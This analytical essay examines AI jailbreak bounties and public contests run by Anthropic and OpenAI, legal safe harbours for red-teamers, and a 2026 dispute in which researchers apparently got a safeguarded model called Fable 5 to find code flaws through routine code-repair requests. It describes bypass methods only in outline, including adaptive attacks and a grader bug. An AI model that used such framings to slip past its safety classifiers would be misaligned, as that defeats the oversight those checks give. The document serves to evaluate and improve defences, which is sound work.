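On 3 February 2025 Anthropic announced these results and opened a week-long public contest on a newer version that refused far less. The contest had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons, and participants moved up when an automatic grader accepted their answer. There was no prize at first, but on 5 February Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

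Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of work. Its results chart shows 339 people passing the first level, so the participant count apparently leaves out anyone who tried that level but didn't pass.

Nobody got past the classifiers on all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days. The Decoder (2025) reports that on 9 February Jan Leike, a researcher at Anthropic, announced the first complete pass but said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. By 13 February Anthropic had decided that one of the four had found one. It called another jailbreak borderline, because the participant had to feed the model parts of the last answer and adapt the method for some other questions. Anthropic paid both advertised prizes, plus $25,000 to the two finishers who had won neither.

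This didn't contradict the bounty result, which was about a different version of the classifiers. But the version nobody broke was too strict to sell, and the more practical one was broken in less than a week. Anthropic pointed out that the contest was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned immediately from the grader whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in real use it could have updated them. Anthropic later confused the two tests, describing a bug bounty "in which one universal jailbreak was found", which made its bounty result look worse than it was.

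### What the winning rule left out

Anthropic had claimed that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, and it gave the top prize to whoever found one. On the day the contest opened, the programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that he was disappointed by the goal. He thought a method that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps.

Anthropic's reason for its rule is that a novice building a weapon has to complete many steps and can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. If this person got a detailed answer 60% of the time, the best record of any participant in the bounty, the chance of getting ten out of ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Anthropic makes a similar calculation in its paper and calls it illustrative.

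The calculation assumes that the questions are independent and that the attacker has only one person's skill. But at the half-detail standard, four reports contained answers to even the hardest question, and more than 30 contained answers to the easiest. Together, the participants had answers to all ten, so an attacker who collected several narrow jailbreaks wouldn't have needed a universal one. This point still holds, though less strongly if, as Anthropic thinks, many of these answers were less useful than their scores suggest because participants had learned to satisfy the grader more than to beat the classifiers.

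Willison's objection applies more to Anthropic's headline than to its paper, which reports the partial successes in detail. Anthropic also paid for partial successes in the bounty, but the public contest advertised no prize for passing only seven levels.

Pliny the Liberator had other complaints. In Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025), a podcast interview, he says that people on Twitter called on him to try the contest, so the publicity seems to have recruited at least one well-known jailbreaker. After about four levels, the page stopped giving him new questions, but the grader passed his old answer each time he resubmitted it, until he reached the end. Anthropic said this was an interface bug, fixed it and told him that there was no winner yet, and he was back at the first level.

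He then refused to continue unless Anthropic released the data it was collecting from participants. By his account, Anthropic offered prize money instead and kept the data. He also said the grader made many mistakes in both directions. Anthropic reviewed the grading and found that rerunning the grader would have changed only 0.26% of results, although the grader had refused to mark 10% of the submissions for one question. But a rerun may miss mistakes that the grader repeats, and outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the chats.

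Pliny also asked what "one jailbreak" means when the questions change and a conversation has several turns. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes a universal jailbreak as a technique that works consistently with a single input. Anthropic's paper allows any prompting approach, including an automated one, and the company still had a borderline case. Both a $20,000 prize and what Anthropic could later say about its classifiers depended on the definition.

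### Schneier's case against cracking contests

Many of these problems predate chatbots. Schneier (1998), in *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests*, argued that an unclaimed prize is very poor evidence that a product is secure. The sponsor usually decides what attackers may see and what counts as winning. In the 1980s, for example, nobody won a contest to break an encryption method called FEAL, although cryptographers repeatedly broke it by other means.

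Schneier also complained that nobody controls the analysis. Ten people who spend 100 hours each may all try the same things or have no idea what they are doing. Prizes are too small to fix this. At $125 an hour, his conservative rate for a competent analyst, $10,000 pays for two weeks of work, and the analyst may well get nothing. He compared such contests to offering $10,000 to anyone who steals a book from his house, since nobody may try simply because no burglar heard about the offer.

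He did approve of a few contests, such as the RSA challenges to factor large numbers, because researchers were already interested in the problem. He and his co-authors also offered $10,000 for the best attack on their own cipher, Twofish, no matter how little it achieved. Anthropic could have met Willison's objection by using this design, because the best partial jailbreak would have won.

In *Quantifying the Strength of Security Systems* (2007), Lie and Satyanarayanan replied that the problem was vendors running the contests. They agreed that vendor-run contests have arbitrary rules and poor rewards, but proposed that a trusted independent organisation run contests instead. A vendor would choose the scenario, time limit and reward, and pay a fee smaller than the reward. The organisation's own experts would look for flaws first, and only a product that passed would go on to the public contest.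 A product that survived would get a certificate with an expiry date.

Customers could then compare similar products by the size of the reward offered for breaking them and how long it had gone unclaimed. Lie and Satyanarayanan don't know how to convert those numbers into a measure of security, and they doubt that surviving ten months makes a product ten times as secure as surviving one. They also worry about fraud, since a vendor could hide a flaw, tell a friend about it and split the reward.

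Anthropic's tests meet Schneier's standards fairly well. Anthropic told the bounty's participants how the defence worked, estimated their hours and published the partial results. But the pay was poor, since the contest's $55,000 comes to about $15 per hour of work and the bounty's $95,000 to about $20. Schneier would have expected skilled people to stay away at those rates, yet four entrants passed every level within a week. His argument is mostly about prizes that nobody wins, so it counts against the bounty much more than the contest.

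Anthropic's contest does less well by Lie and Satyanarayanan's standards, because the company chose the questions, judged the answers and kept the records. The results also can't be compared with those of other companies' models, which were not tested with the same questions and prize. An independent judge would have made the ruling of 13 February easier to trust, although few people are likely to suspect a company of falsely reporting that its own system was beaten.

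### Newer classifiers and larger prizes

Anthropic kept running bounties as it rebuilt the classifiers. In May 2025 it offered invited testers up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an unreleased version of the classifiers, and then moved the testers on to Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025). It also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks found on social media and other public forums. It later raised the top reward to $35,000. Anthropic increased the pay for universal jailbreaks and cut it for methods that got answers to fewer questions, which is the opposite of what Willison wanted.

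Anthropic published results for four systems in January 2026. In the table, a serious weakness is a method that got a system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, and a universal jailbreak is one that got it to answer all eight.

| System | Attempts | Serious weaknesses | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
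| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Anthropic announced that the final version had the lowest rate of successful attacks it had ever measured, and that no red-teamer had yet discovered a universal jailbreak. Both statements are accurate, but 198,000 attempts are weak evidence that the final version is better than the older design. At the older design's rate, that many attempts would produce about 1.1 universal jailbreaks on average. They would produce no universal jailbreaks about a third of the time, and at most one serious weakness about 12% of the time. These estimates treat all attempts as equally good and independent, which they weren't, but proving that the final version is better would still take a much longer bounty. It may well be better, and it is cheaper to run.

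According to a footnote, nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak of the two-stage classifier, but experts working outside the bounty did, with automated tools and substantial effort. This is a small example of Schneier's argument, and the evidence comes from the sponsor. The classifier was an intermediate system, so the result doesn't refute the claim about the final one. But a reader who knew only the bounty result would have thought the intermediate system was unbroken too.

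In mid-2026, after Fable 5 returned to the market, Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of the model and published its draft severity scale. The announcement doesn't mention rewards or secrecy. Extracting Claude's system prompt is out of scope because Anthropic doesn't consider it a cybersecurity risk, and the company adds that it publishes those prompts itself. The system prompt Pliny posted for Fable 5 would therefore not have qualified.

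0DIN, a bounty programme independent of Anthropic, said it already held 11 Fable 5 jailbreaks when a single one made headlines. An outside programme like this is closer to what Lie and Satyanarayanan had in mind. But 0DIN was also promoting its own catalogue, and readers can't tell from the number alone whether any of the 11 gave an attacker much uplift.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

In July 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first single prompt to answer all ten of its biology and chemistry questions from a fresh chat, and $10,000 to the first team to answer all ten with several prompts (OpenAI, 2025). In August it offered the same prizes for GPT-5 and added the condition that the prompt must not trigger moderation (OpenAI, 2025).

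OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the ten questions to five, which made the requirement to clear all of them easier to meet. Testers could use the model only in Codex Desktop and had from 28 April to 27 July to test it, according to heise online's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*. Before that round ended, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000 for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

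Every round has required an application or an invitation, and a confidentiality agreement. In the first three, the agreement covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. When OpenAI doubled the reward, it didn't say whether anybody had won the earlier rounds, and any participants who know have agreed to keep it confidential. OpenAI may have raised the reward to attract better testers after nobody won, or to get more winning entries after somebody did.

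OpenAI has good reason to keep the prompts secret, as with NBC News's jailbreak, but it could publish overall results at little risk. Anthropic did so for its first bounty, reporting how many people took part, how long they spent and how many questions they got the model to answer.

Secrecy also changes who finds a bounty worthwhile. A tester who can't talk about a break gets almost no attention for it, so in the incentive model A is close to zero and the expected return is roughly pB − c. The one universal jailbreak of Anthropic's second system in the table took 100 hours to find. Even at Schneier's 1998 rate of $125 an hour, a tester facing the same amount of work would need a one-in-four chance of winning OpenAI's $50,000 to break even. People who jailbreak for fun may accept worse odds, but many also like to show off the result.

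Exceptional critical findings about ordinary security flaws can now earn more than three times OpenAI's top reward for a biology jailbreak, as Pogorelec reported in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026).

### Testers without an invitation

Anthropic admitted only about half the applicants to its first bounty, and OpenAI vets everyone who joins its biology programme. Other people can test a chatbot through an ordinary account. But in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk on a co-written paper, researcher Shayne Longpre says that outsiders fear breaking the terms of service and losing their accounts, as has happened at many companies, and that some also worry about hurting their chances of a job there. Because companies give explicit permission only through selective access programmes, the people with the fewest connections face the most risk.

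OpenAI and Anthropic now pay some people to test whether models like ChatGPT and Claude can be jailbroken in ways that threaten US national security, so the Federation of American Scientists' claim that researchers are not allowed to do this is too sweeping. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic also welcomes jailbreak reports from anyone by email, though this does not by itself permit the testing that produces them.

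Longpre and colleagues propose a safe harbour, under which developers would voluntarily promise to protect clearly defined good-faith research. Stanford HAI's 2025 policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, which also calls for safe harbours, found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection and that company policies often discouraged outside testing. Longpre and colleagues have separately called for shared flaw reporting, so that developers learn about weaknesses found in others' models that their own may also have.

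In January 2026, HackerOne introduced a standard text that companies can adopt to protect good-faith AI researchers. Companies that adopt it agree to treat such research as authorised, refrain from legal action, waive some of their terms of service and support researchers if third parties pursue them (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Adoption is optional for HackerOne's customers, and the text covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls. CyberScoop reports that it builds on a policy the US Justice Department announced four years earlier of not bringing criminal charges over good-faith security research.

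Anthropic has adopted parts of these proposals. In its public bug bounty policy of May 2026, it promises not to take legal action against researchers who, in its "sole determination", have followed the policy in good faith. It also says it will never try to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other companies, which is a small step towards shared reporting. But the programme excludes jailbreaks and directs reports of them to an email address, so a jailbreaker can't be sure that the legal promise applies. Researchers must also keep quiet about a flaw until Anthropic confirms it in writing, and the policy sets no deadline for this confirmation.

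The AI safe harbour field in HackerOne's record of this policy is blank. It is also blank in the record for an older Anthropic programme, now closed, although that record does show HackerOne's general safe harbour for security research. A blank field doesn't mean permission is refused, but a cautious academic would presumably want explicit permission before risking their account. OpenAI gives permission under its biology bounty only to the people it accepts.

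Testers who accept an invitation may also have to give up the right to publish. John V, who works with Pliny in a hacker group called BT6, told Latent Space that companies ask the group to test new systems under contracts that forbid it to discuss the results. When the group asks to publish the data, he said, the companies lose interest. He added that the group would rather accept the secrecy than miss the chance to test the latest technology. Testers who insist on publishing have to work without an invitation, usually with less access and no promise that they can keep their accounts.

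## How companies respond: the Fable 5 dispute of June 2026

A company whose safeguards have failed in public can respond in about seven ways. It can fix the weakness, as Meta said it had done after CNN's test, or point to a newer model, as Google and OpenAI did. It can dispute that the result is a jailbreak, or say that the output was harmless or already public. Anthropic said both about Pliny's screenshots of Fable 5. It can also pay the finder, ban the account or revise the claim.

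Outsiders can learn much more from some of these responses than from others. If a company says the information was already public, anyone who has the output can check. A fix implies that there was a flaw, but companies seldom say what they changed. Pointing to a newer model proves nothing until somebody repeats the test on that model. Payment may come with a confidentiality agreement, and a ban stops the testing along with the misuse. Companies seem least willing to revise the original claim. Oracle, for example, explained what it had meant by "unbreakable" but kept using the word.

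Anthropic gave most of these responses in June 2026, in a dispute over one report by researchers at Amazon. The case is unusually well documented, although very few outsiders have read the report.

### The claims of 9 June

Anthropic had been calling this kind of model dangerous since April, when it restricted Mythos Preview. In its launch post for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it again warned that "Mythos-class models have reached a threshold where they present significant risks" and said Mythos 5 had "the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world". Fable 5 was the same model with safeguards that Anthropic described as "now robust enough for a general release".

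The post gave several test results in support. Fable's classifiers stopped it from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks, though nobody in that test tried to get around the safeguards. An unnamed outside partner found that Fable complied with none of the partner's harmful single-message requests, with or without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. In an internal test, an automated attacker had 400 turns to get help with a short hacking task and could rewind or restart whenever the model blocked it. Anthropic reported that Fable resisted the attacker better than the company's earlier public models had. It added that it had seen no successful jailbreaks on "more complex and realistic tasks", which suggests that the attacker did succeed on some simple ones.

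Anthropic admitted that it probably couldn't rule out universal jailbreaks and wrote that it aimed to make any remaining ones "sufficiently slow and costly" that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale. Three days later, it said that it had "stated this clearly" at launch. That is accurate for universal jailbreaks but somewhat overstated for narrow ones. The main text of the launch post doesn't discuss narrow jailbreaks, although a reader could infer that a model open to universal ones is open to narrow ones too.

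Customers were the first to notice how strict Fable 5's safeguards were. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that, the day after the launch, asking Fable "What is protein?" produced a reply from the weaker fallback model. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, advertised Fable 5's "strong safeguards designed to make it safe for broader use" when it began selling the model.

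### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Amazon was an odd company to set off a crisis at Anthropic. It had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and planned to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. Amazon was also selling the model that its researchers were testing.

The researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities by asking it for routine code repair. According to *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read their report, said they had used only publicly known flaws and flaws they had planted themselves. The report discussed no new vulnerabilities in real code. Anthropic said that in one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

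Amazon's reason for running the test is unclear. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), a later reconstruction, describes what followed as almost accidental. Amazon told Anthropic about the problem first. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a scheduled call about something else, and they sent him to Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary. Jassy reportedly told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies.

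At least five companies besides Amazon contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The article doesn't name the other companies or describe any tests of their own.

Accounts of 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat. Both sources are anonymous, and each has an interest in having their own version believed.

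The export-control letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rang the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, after realising the order would have this effect. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

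The bypass alone doesn't easily explain why the order included Mythos 5. Its approved users already had the model with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, so they had nothing to bypass. But the government had other worries about Mythos. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that officials had approved 111 organisations for access, and that Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic was also suing the Pentagon over a separate contract dispute. Amazon's report may therefore have prompted the order without being the main reason for it.

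### Was it a jailbreak?

Anthropic responded within hours. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the finding as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" that had turned up a few minor flaws, all already known. It said other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass. The company argued that if the government recalled models over findings like this, nobody in the industry could release a new one. The statement didn't mention the code demonstrating an exploit, which Anthropic disclosed on 30 June.

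By then Anthropic had run a comparison, in which Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the flaws in Amazon's report. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration of the exploit, including Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models. This is the best evidence either side has published. It addresses uplift directly and suggests that the answers Amazon obtained gave an attacker nothing new.

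The comparison doesn't show what else the same request could have gotten from Fable. Much weaker models also found the flaws in Amazon's test, so the flaws were evidently easy to find, and the test couldn't distinguish a Mythos-class model from an ordinary one. The government had reason to care whether a request for routine repair would also make Fable reveal flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find.

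Testers could measure the bypass's uplift fairly directly by collecting code with flaws that Mythos 5 finds and Opus 4.8 misses, giving it to Fable 5 with the same request, and counting how many of the flaws it reports. If Fable 5 reported most of them, the uplift would be real, however routine the request sounded, and if it reported none, Anthropic's description would be right. Anthropic wrote that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but that statement could hold under either result if nobody looked for such capabilities.

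A US official told Axios that the government had conducted its own tests, but the article gives no results. AInauten's *The White House Wants Anthropic to Block All Jailbreaks* (2026), a short summary of a WIRED article, says that the NSA had found ways around Fable's limits on cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. If true, that would be a much bigger problem than the one Amazon reported. However, the account is second-hand and gives no details, and Anthropic said on 12 June that it knew of only one potential jailbreak shared with the government.

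### The reviewer Anthropic chose

Before the order, Anthropic had privately sent Amazon's report to Moussouris and asked for her opinion. She runs Luta Security, a company that helps organisations handle reports of software flaws. She also created the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon and sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order.

Moussouris rejected the word "bypass" and told The Atlantic that the behaviour was "the model working as intended" (quoted in Willison, 2026). She argued in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that defenders must be able to ask a model to repair code, explain the repair and write tests to confirm it works. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. That ability could also help an attacker, but removing it would make the model worse at defence.

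Her argument about defence is convincing, and it applies to every capable model. But "working as intended" doesn't match Anthropic's description of Fable 5. Anthropic called the behaviour a borderline case that its safeguards were supposed to block as a precaution, even though it was unlikely to be dangerous. The safeguards let it through, so Anthropic's interpretation, that somebody had got into the safety margin but no further, is more accurate than its reviewer's.

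Moussouris said that Anthropic wasn't paying her, but she already had firm views on export controls. She had spent years renegotiating an international agreement whose rules on "intrusion software" had accidentally covered defensive work. That experience makes her well qualified, but it also meant that the administration could guess her answer. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) relays an Axios report in which a source familiar with the administration's thinking said that officials saw her as a "radical Democrat" and that choosing her might have made things worse. A reviewer chosen jointly by Anthropic and the government would have been harder to dismiss.

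Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. About 100 security professionals signed it, including Moussouris. The letter described Mythos-class models as good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". Moussouris noted that her colleagues hadn't read Amazon's report, so their signatures are only evidence about how defenders use AI and can't be used to assess what Amazon found.

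The letter is also hard to reconcile with the launch post, because Anthropic's supporters defended the company by playing down the danger it had advertised a week earlier. They may have been right about ordinary code review, which many models do well. But Kahn points out that Mythos was the first model to complete both simulated networks that the UK's AI Security Institute used to test hacking ability, and that its special strength was chaining several flaws into a complete attack.

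### David Sacks's argument

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers and formerly the administration's head of AI policy, made the most forceful public case for the order in a post on 13 June, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). According to Sacks, a partner trusted by both sides had found a way through the guardrails separating Fable from Mythos's hacking abilities. He said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused. Sacks called this inconsistent for a company that presented itself as putting safety first and had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. He argued that a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon was hard to call anything but serious.

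The word "cyberweapon" is Sacks's. Anthropic didn't use it in its launch post or its two statements about the order, though the launch post's phrase "serious damage" isn't much milder.

His conclusion doesn't follow from the danger claim alone. Fable uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5 even for harmless tasks such as writing a birthday poem, so how serious a bypass is depends on which abilities it gives access to. As Moussouris and Anthropic describe it, Amazon's test got Fable to find easy flaws. Nobody has shown publicly that it got Fable to produce the chained attacks that made Mythos alarming.

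Sacks had a stronger argument about consistency. Anthropic had justified restricting Mythos by what attackers might do with it, so it was in a weak position to ask for leniency over a bypass of the safeguards before anybody had measured the bypass's extent. According to Nolan, Amodei argued on the calls that the bypass was narrow. Officials thought Amazon's findings were "proof" enough, according to a Politico account cited by IAPP.

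Anthropic could reply that it had given warning. A source close to the company told Axios that it had told the government about the release several times without hearing an objection, and the launch post had said that jailbreaks would probably always exist. Anthropic is also right that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would leave no leading models on the market, because they all have them.

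But the administration's complaint was partly about how Anthropic responded. A source familiar with its thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been "overly confident", and that the order would never have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it as isolated. Another Axios report, quoted by Willison (2026), suggested that the solution might be an "attitude fix". If these sources are right, it mattered a lot that Anthropic disputed the finding before fixing the problem. A temporary pause would have cost it a few days of sales and wouldn't have required it to agree that the bypass was dangerous.

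### The fix and its price

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend. By 16 June the talks had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan. Press reports said officials were demanding guardrails nobody could bypass. No developer knows how to build those. The eventual solution was a new classifier, which Anthropic trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

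The government let some US organisations back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 was available to the public again the next day.

Anthropic and the government describe this period differently. Anthropic says that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". A US official told Axios that the centre and the NSA had found Anthropic's first changes inadequate and had required the company to do more. Both accounts could be true, because safeguards can be very strong by industry standards and still fall short of what a government wants. But if the centre considered the old safeguards that strong, it is harder to explain why the public had to wait nearly three weeks for new ones.

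The 99% figure covers only the technique tested, and Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts it is based on or how much the wording varied. It also covers only Fable's answers. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 responds instead, and Anthropic's comparison found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same flaws. Unless Opus's safeguards prevent it, a user who repeated Amazon's test might learn much the same things from Opus. The new classifier is more useful against attempts to find flaws too difficult for Opus, but no public test shows that the old classifier had let such attempts through.

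The classifier also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests. The best public measure of this effect is in *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*, by Mercor, a company that runs AI benchmarks. The returned model scores 54.8% on a software engineering test, about 10 points lower than in June, while Opus 4.8, its fallback model, scores 45.3%. Fable's lead over Opus therefore shrank by about half, from roughly 19.5 points to 9.5. Mercor attributes the drop to the new classifier and found almost no change on other kinds of professional work.

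Moussouris had predicted this. Around 14 June she wrote that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying to fix it would only weaken the model for defence. The first claim looks too strong if the 99% figure is right, but the second has held up well. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she complains that routine debugging is what defenders do all day, and that most of them will never qualify for Mythos 5. She also expects other American developers to over-block so that the government doesn't single them out.

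By this point Anthropic had disputed the finding, said the output was widely available, and fixed the weakness. It opened a HackerOne programme for outside reports and began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon and others. It also pointed to older, weaker models rather than to a newer one of its own.

Anthropic also revised a claim without drawing attention to the change. At launch, the company described Fable 5 as a model it had "made safe for general use". In its post of 30 June, it wrote that the safeguards were there "to make it safer for general use". The second version is more accurate and much harder to refute. But in the same post Anthropic strengthened another claim, saying that Fable 5 "provides no such unique offensive capabilities" as Mythos 5 because its safeguards were the strongest the company had ever applied. A single jailbreak with Mythos-level uplift would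 disprove this claim.

### What Amazon has said

During the dispute, Amazon did not publicly confirm or deny testing Fable 5. A spokesman told the Washington Examiner that governments often ask for the company's advice on security risks and that "we don't share the details of these discussions".

The day before Fable returned to Amazon's cloud service, AWS published *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, in which its head of security, Amy Herzog, writes that Amazon's AI Red Team had worked with Anthropic to improve Fable's protections. She says the new guardrails further reduce the risk of misuse "without giving adversaries significant new security capabilities". She doesn't mention the June report, Jassy's calls or the export controls.

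Herzog also says the guardrails' most important purpose is to keep adversaries from doing "deep vulnerability research" with the model. By that standard, a test on known and planted flaws found a weakness peripheral to the guardrails' main purpose. Amazon has never said publicly whether its researchers saw it that way, or whether Jassy described it that way to Bessent. An answer to either question would settle much of the argument over who exaggerated.

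Amazon had little to gain from the shutdown. It lost a product it had been selling for three days, and one engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues were joking that Amazon had "snitched" on Anthropic. Commercial rivalry is therefore a weak explanation for the report, though Amazon does develop competing models.

### Why a narrow finding looked large

The same kind of output from another model would have drawn little attention. Anthropic's comparison shows that GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, but the government didn't restrict them. An administration official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar set by Mythos. Officials were reacting to their beliefs about the model as well as to the test's output.

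A hypothetical example shows how this can happen even when officials act reasonably. They hear about a bypass and think there is a 5% chance that it opens up everything behind the safeguards. For an ordinary model, they put the resulting harm at 100, so the expected harm is 0.05 × 100 = 5. For a model whose developer says it could cause serious damage, they put the harm at 10,000, so the expected harm is 500. If shutting down either model would cause a harm of 50, they will shut down only the second, even though the evidence about the bypass is the same for both.

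A developer's claim that its model is dangerous raises the estimated harm in this calculation, and its claim that safeguards contain the danger can raise the estimated probability. Anthropic had said its classifiers made a Mythos-class model fit for public use. When an ordinary-sounding request got past them, officials could reasonably wonder what else would. A model designed to answer the same request would not raise that doubt, because no safeguard would have failed.

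This also explains why Anthropic's best argument didn't work at first. Anthropic proved that the harm so far was small by showing that weaker models could find the same flaws, but the officials in the example are worried about the remaining 5% chance. A test on difficult flaws could have addressed that. If it had lowered the chance to 0.1%, the expected harm would have fallen to 10, well below the cost of a shutdown.

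It is impossible to say how much of the government's reaction came from Anthropic's claims. Mythos was unusually good at hacking, as the British tests had found, so officials might have worried even if Anthropic had said nothing. They also distrusted the company for other reasons, and the NSA was reportedly pushing for export controls before Fable's release. Still, the official's explanation to Axios, Sacks's argument and the lack of action against other models all fit the idea that the claims made the finding look more serious.

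The official also said that any future model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration first. This requirement gives developers a reason to describe a new model as slightly less capable than Mythos. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned in Nolan's article that it could also make them less open with the government. OpenAI had seen what could happen when a developer called its model dangerous, and its own GPT-5.6 was on hold in early July while it talked to officials. It still announced in September that Astra had reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

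## What a published break or a failed attempt proves

Anthropic and the US government disagreed about Amazon's report partly because they were answering different questions. Officials cared that somebody had got past Fable 5's safeguards, while Anthropic replied that the model's answers gave an attacker nothing new, and both could be right. News about jailbreaks often has this problem because "jailbreak" covers several different findings.

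### Four questions behind one headline

A single successful attack shows only that somebody can break the safeguards, at least in the version tested. Determining how often an attack works requires a count of all attempts, including the failures. Measuring the effort it takes requires a log of the hours and skills used. Measuring whether the model's answer gives the attacker any uplift requires a comparison with what people can do without the model.

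| Kind of test | Can anyone break it? | How often? | How much effort? | Uplift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release-day post | Yes, if genuine | No | No | No |
| Newsroom test | Yes | Only if reporters count every attempt | Roughly | Partly, if an expert reads the answers |
| Large set of automated attacks | Yes | Yes, for those attacks | Only if testers record the cost | No |
| Bounty or contest | Yes, if somebody wins | Per tester, roughly | Yes, if the organiser logs hours | No |
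| Timed expert attack | Yes | No | Yes, for experts | No |
| Trial with a comparison group | No | No | No | Yes |

Even a measured success rate depends on the attacker's methods. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tried 7,826 harmful requests, generated hundreds of thousands of attack attempts and had three AI judges vote on every apparent success. Fixed ways of disguising a request almost never worked, but attacks that adapted as they went did much better, and the strongest broke Opus 4.8 on at least 11% of the requests. A tester who used only the fixed disguises could honestly have reported a rate near zero for the same model.

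A model that answers many requests it should refuse doesn't necessarily give many dangerous answers either. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tested Astra for OpenAI, found that the model with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had refused 66.2% and allowed 99%. The harmless requests make this a fairer test than CNN's, which had none. But when SecureBio assessed Sol, it pointed out that the answers a model gives instead of refusing vary a lot in risk, so these figures don't mean that Astra gives dangerous help with 17% of the requests it should refuse.

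### What 183 failures prove

Suppose every tester has the same chance p of finding a universal jailbreak, and they all work independently. The chance that n testers all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with n failures, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When all n testers fail and n is large, the 95% upper bound on the share of testers able to succeed is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. All 183 active testers failed in Anthropic's first classifier bounty, so the upper bound is 3/183, or one tester in 61 (1.6%).

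In Anthropic's public contest in February 2025, one of 339 participants, or 0.3%, found a universal jailbreak. If each of the bounty's 183 testers had had the same chance, all of them would have failed about 58% of the time, so the bounty would probably have found nothing even if a universal jailbreak existed. Someone who had thought "no tester can find one" and "each tester has a 0.3% chance" equally likely should have become only 63% confident in the first after hearing the bounty's result, which is weak evidence from thousands of hours of testing.

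The comparison is rough, partly because the two tests used different classifier versions and different questions. Effort also varied widely, since a bounty participant could count as active after 15 queries, while others presumably spent weeks. Jailbreakers read the same papers and follow the same accounts, so 183 people may have tried far fewer than 183 independent ideas. If they were equivalent to 50 independent testers, the upper bound would rise to about 6%.

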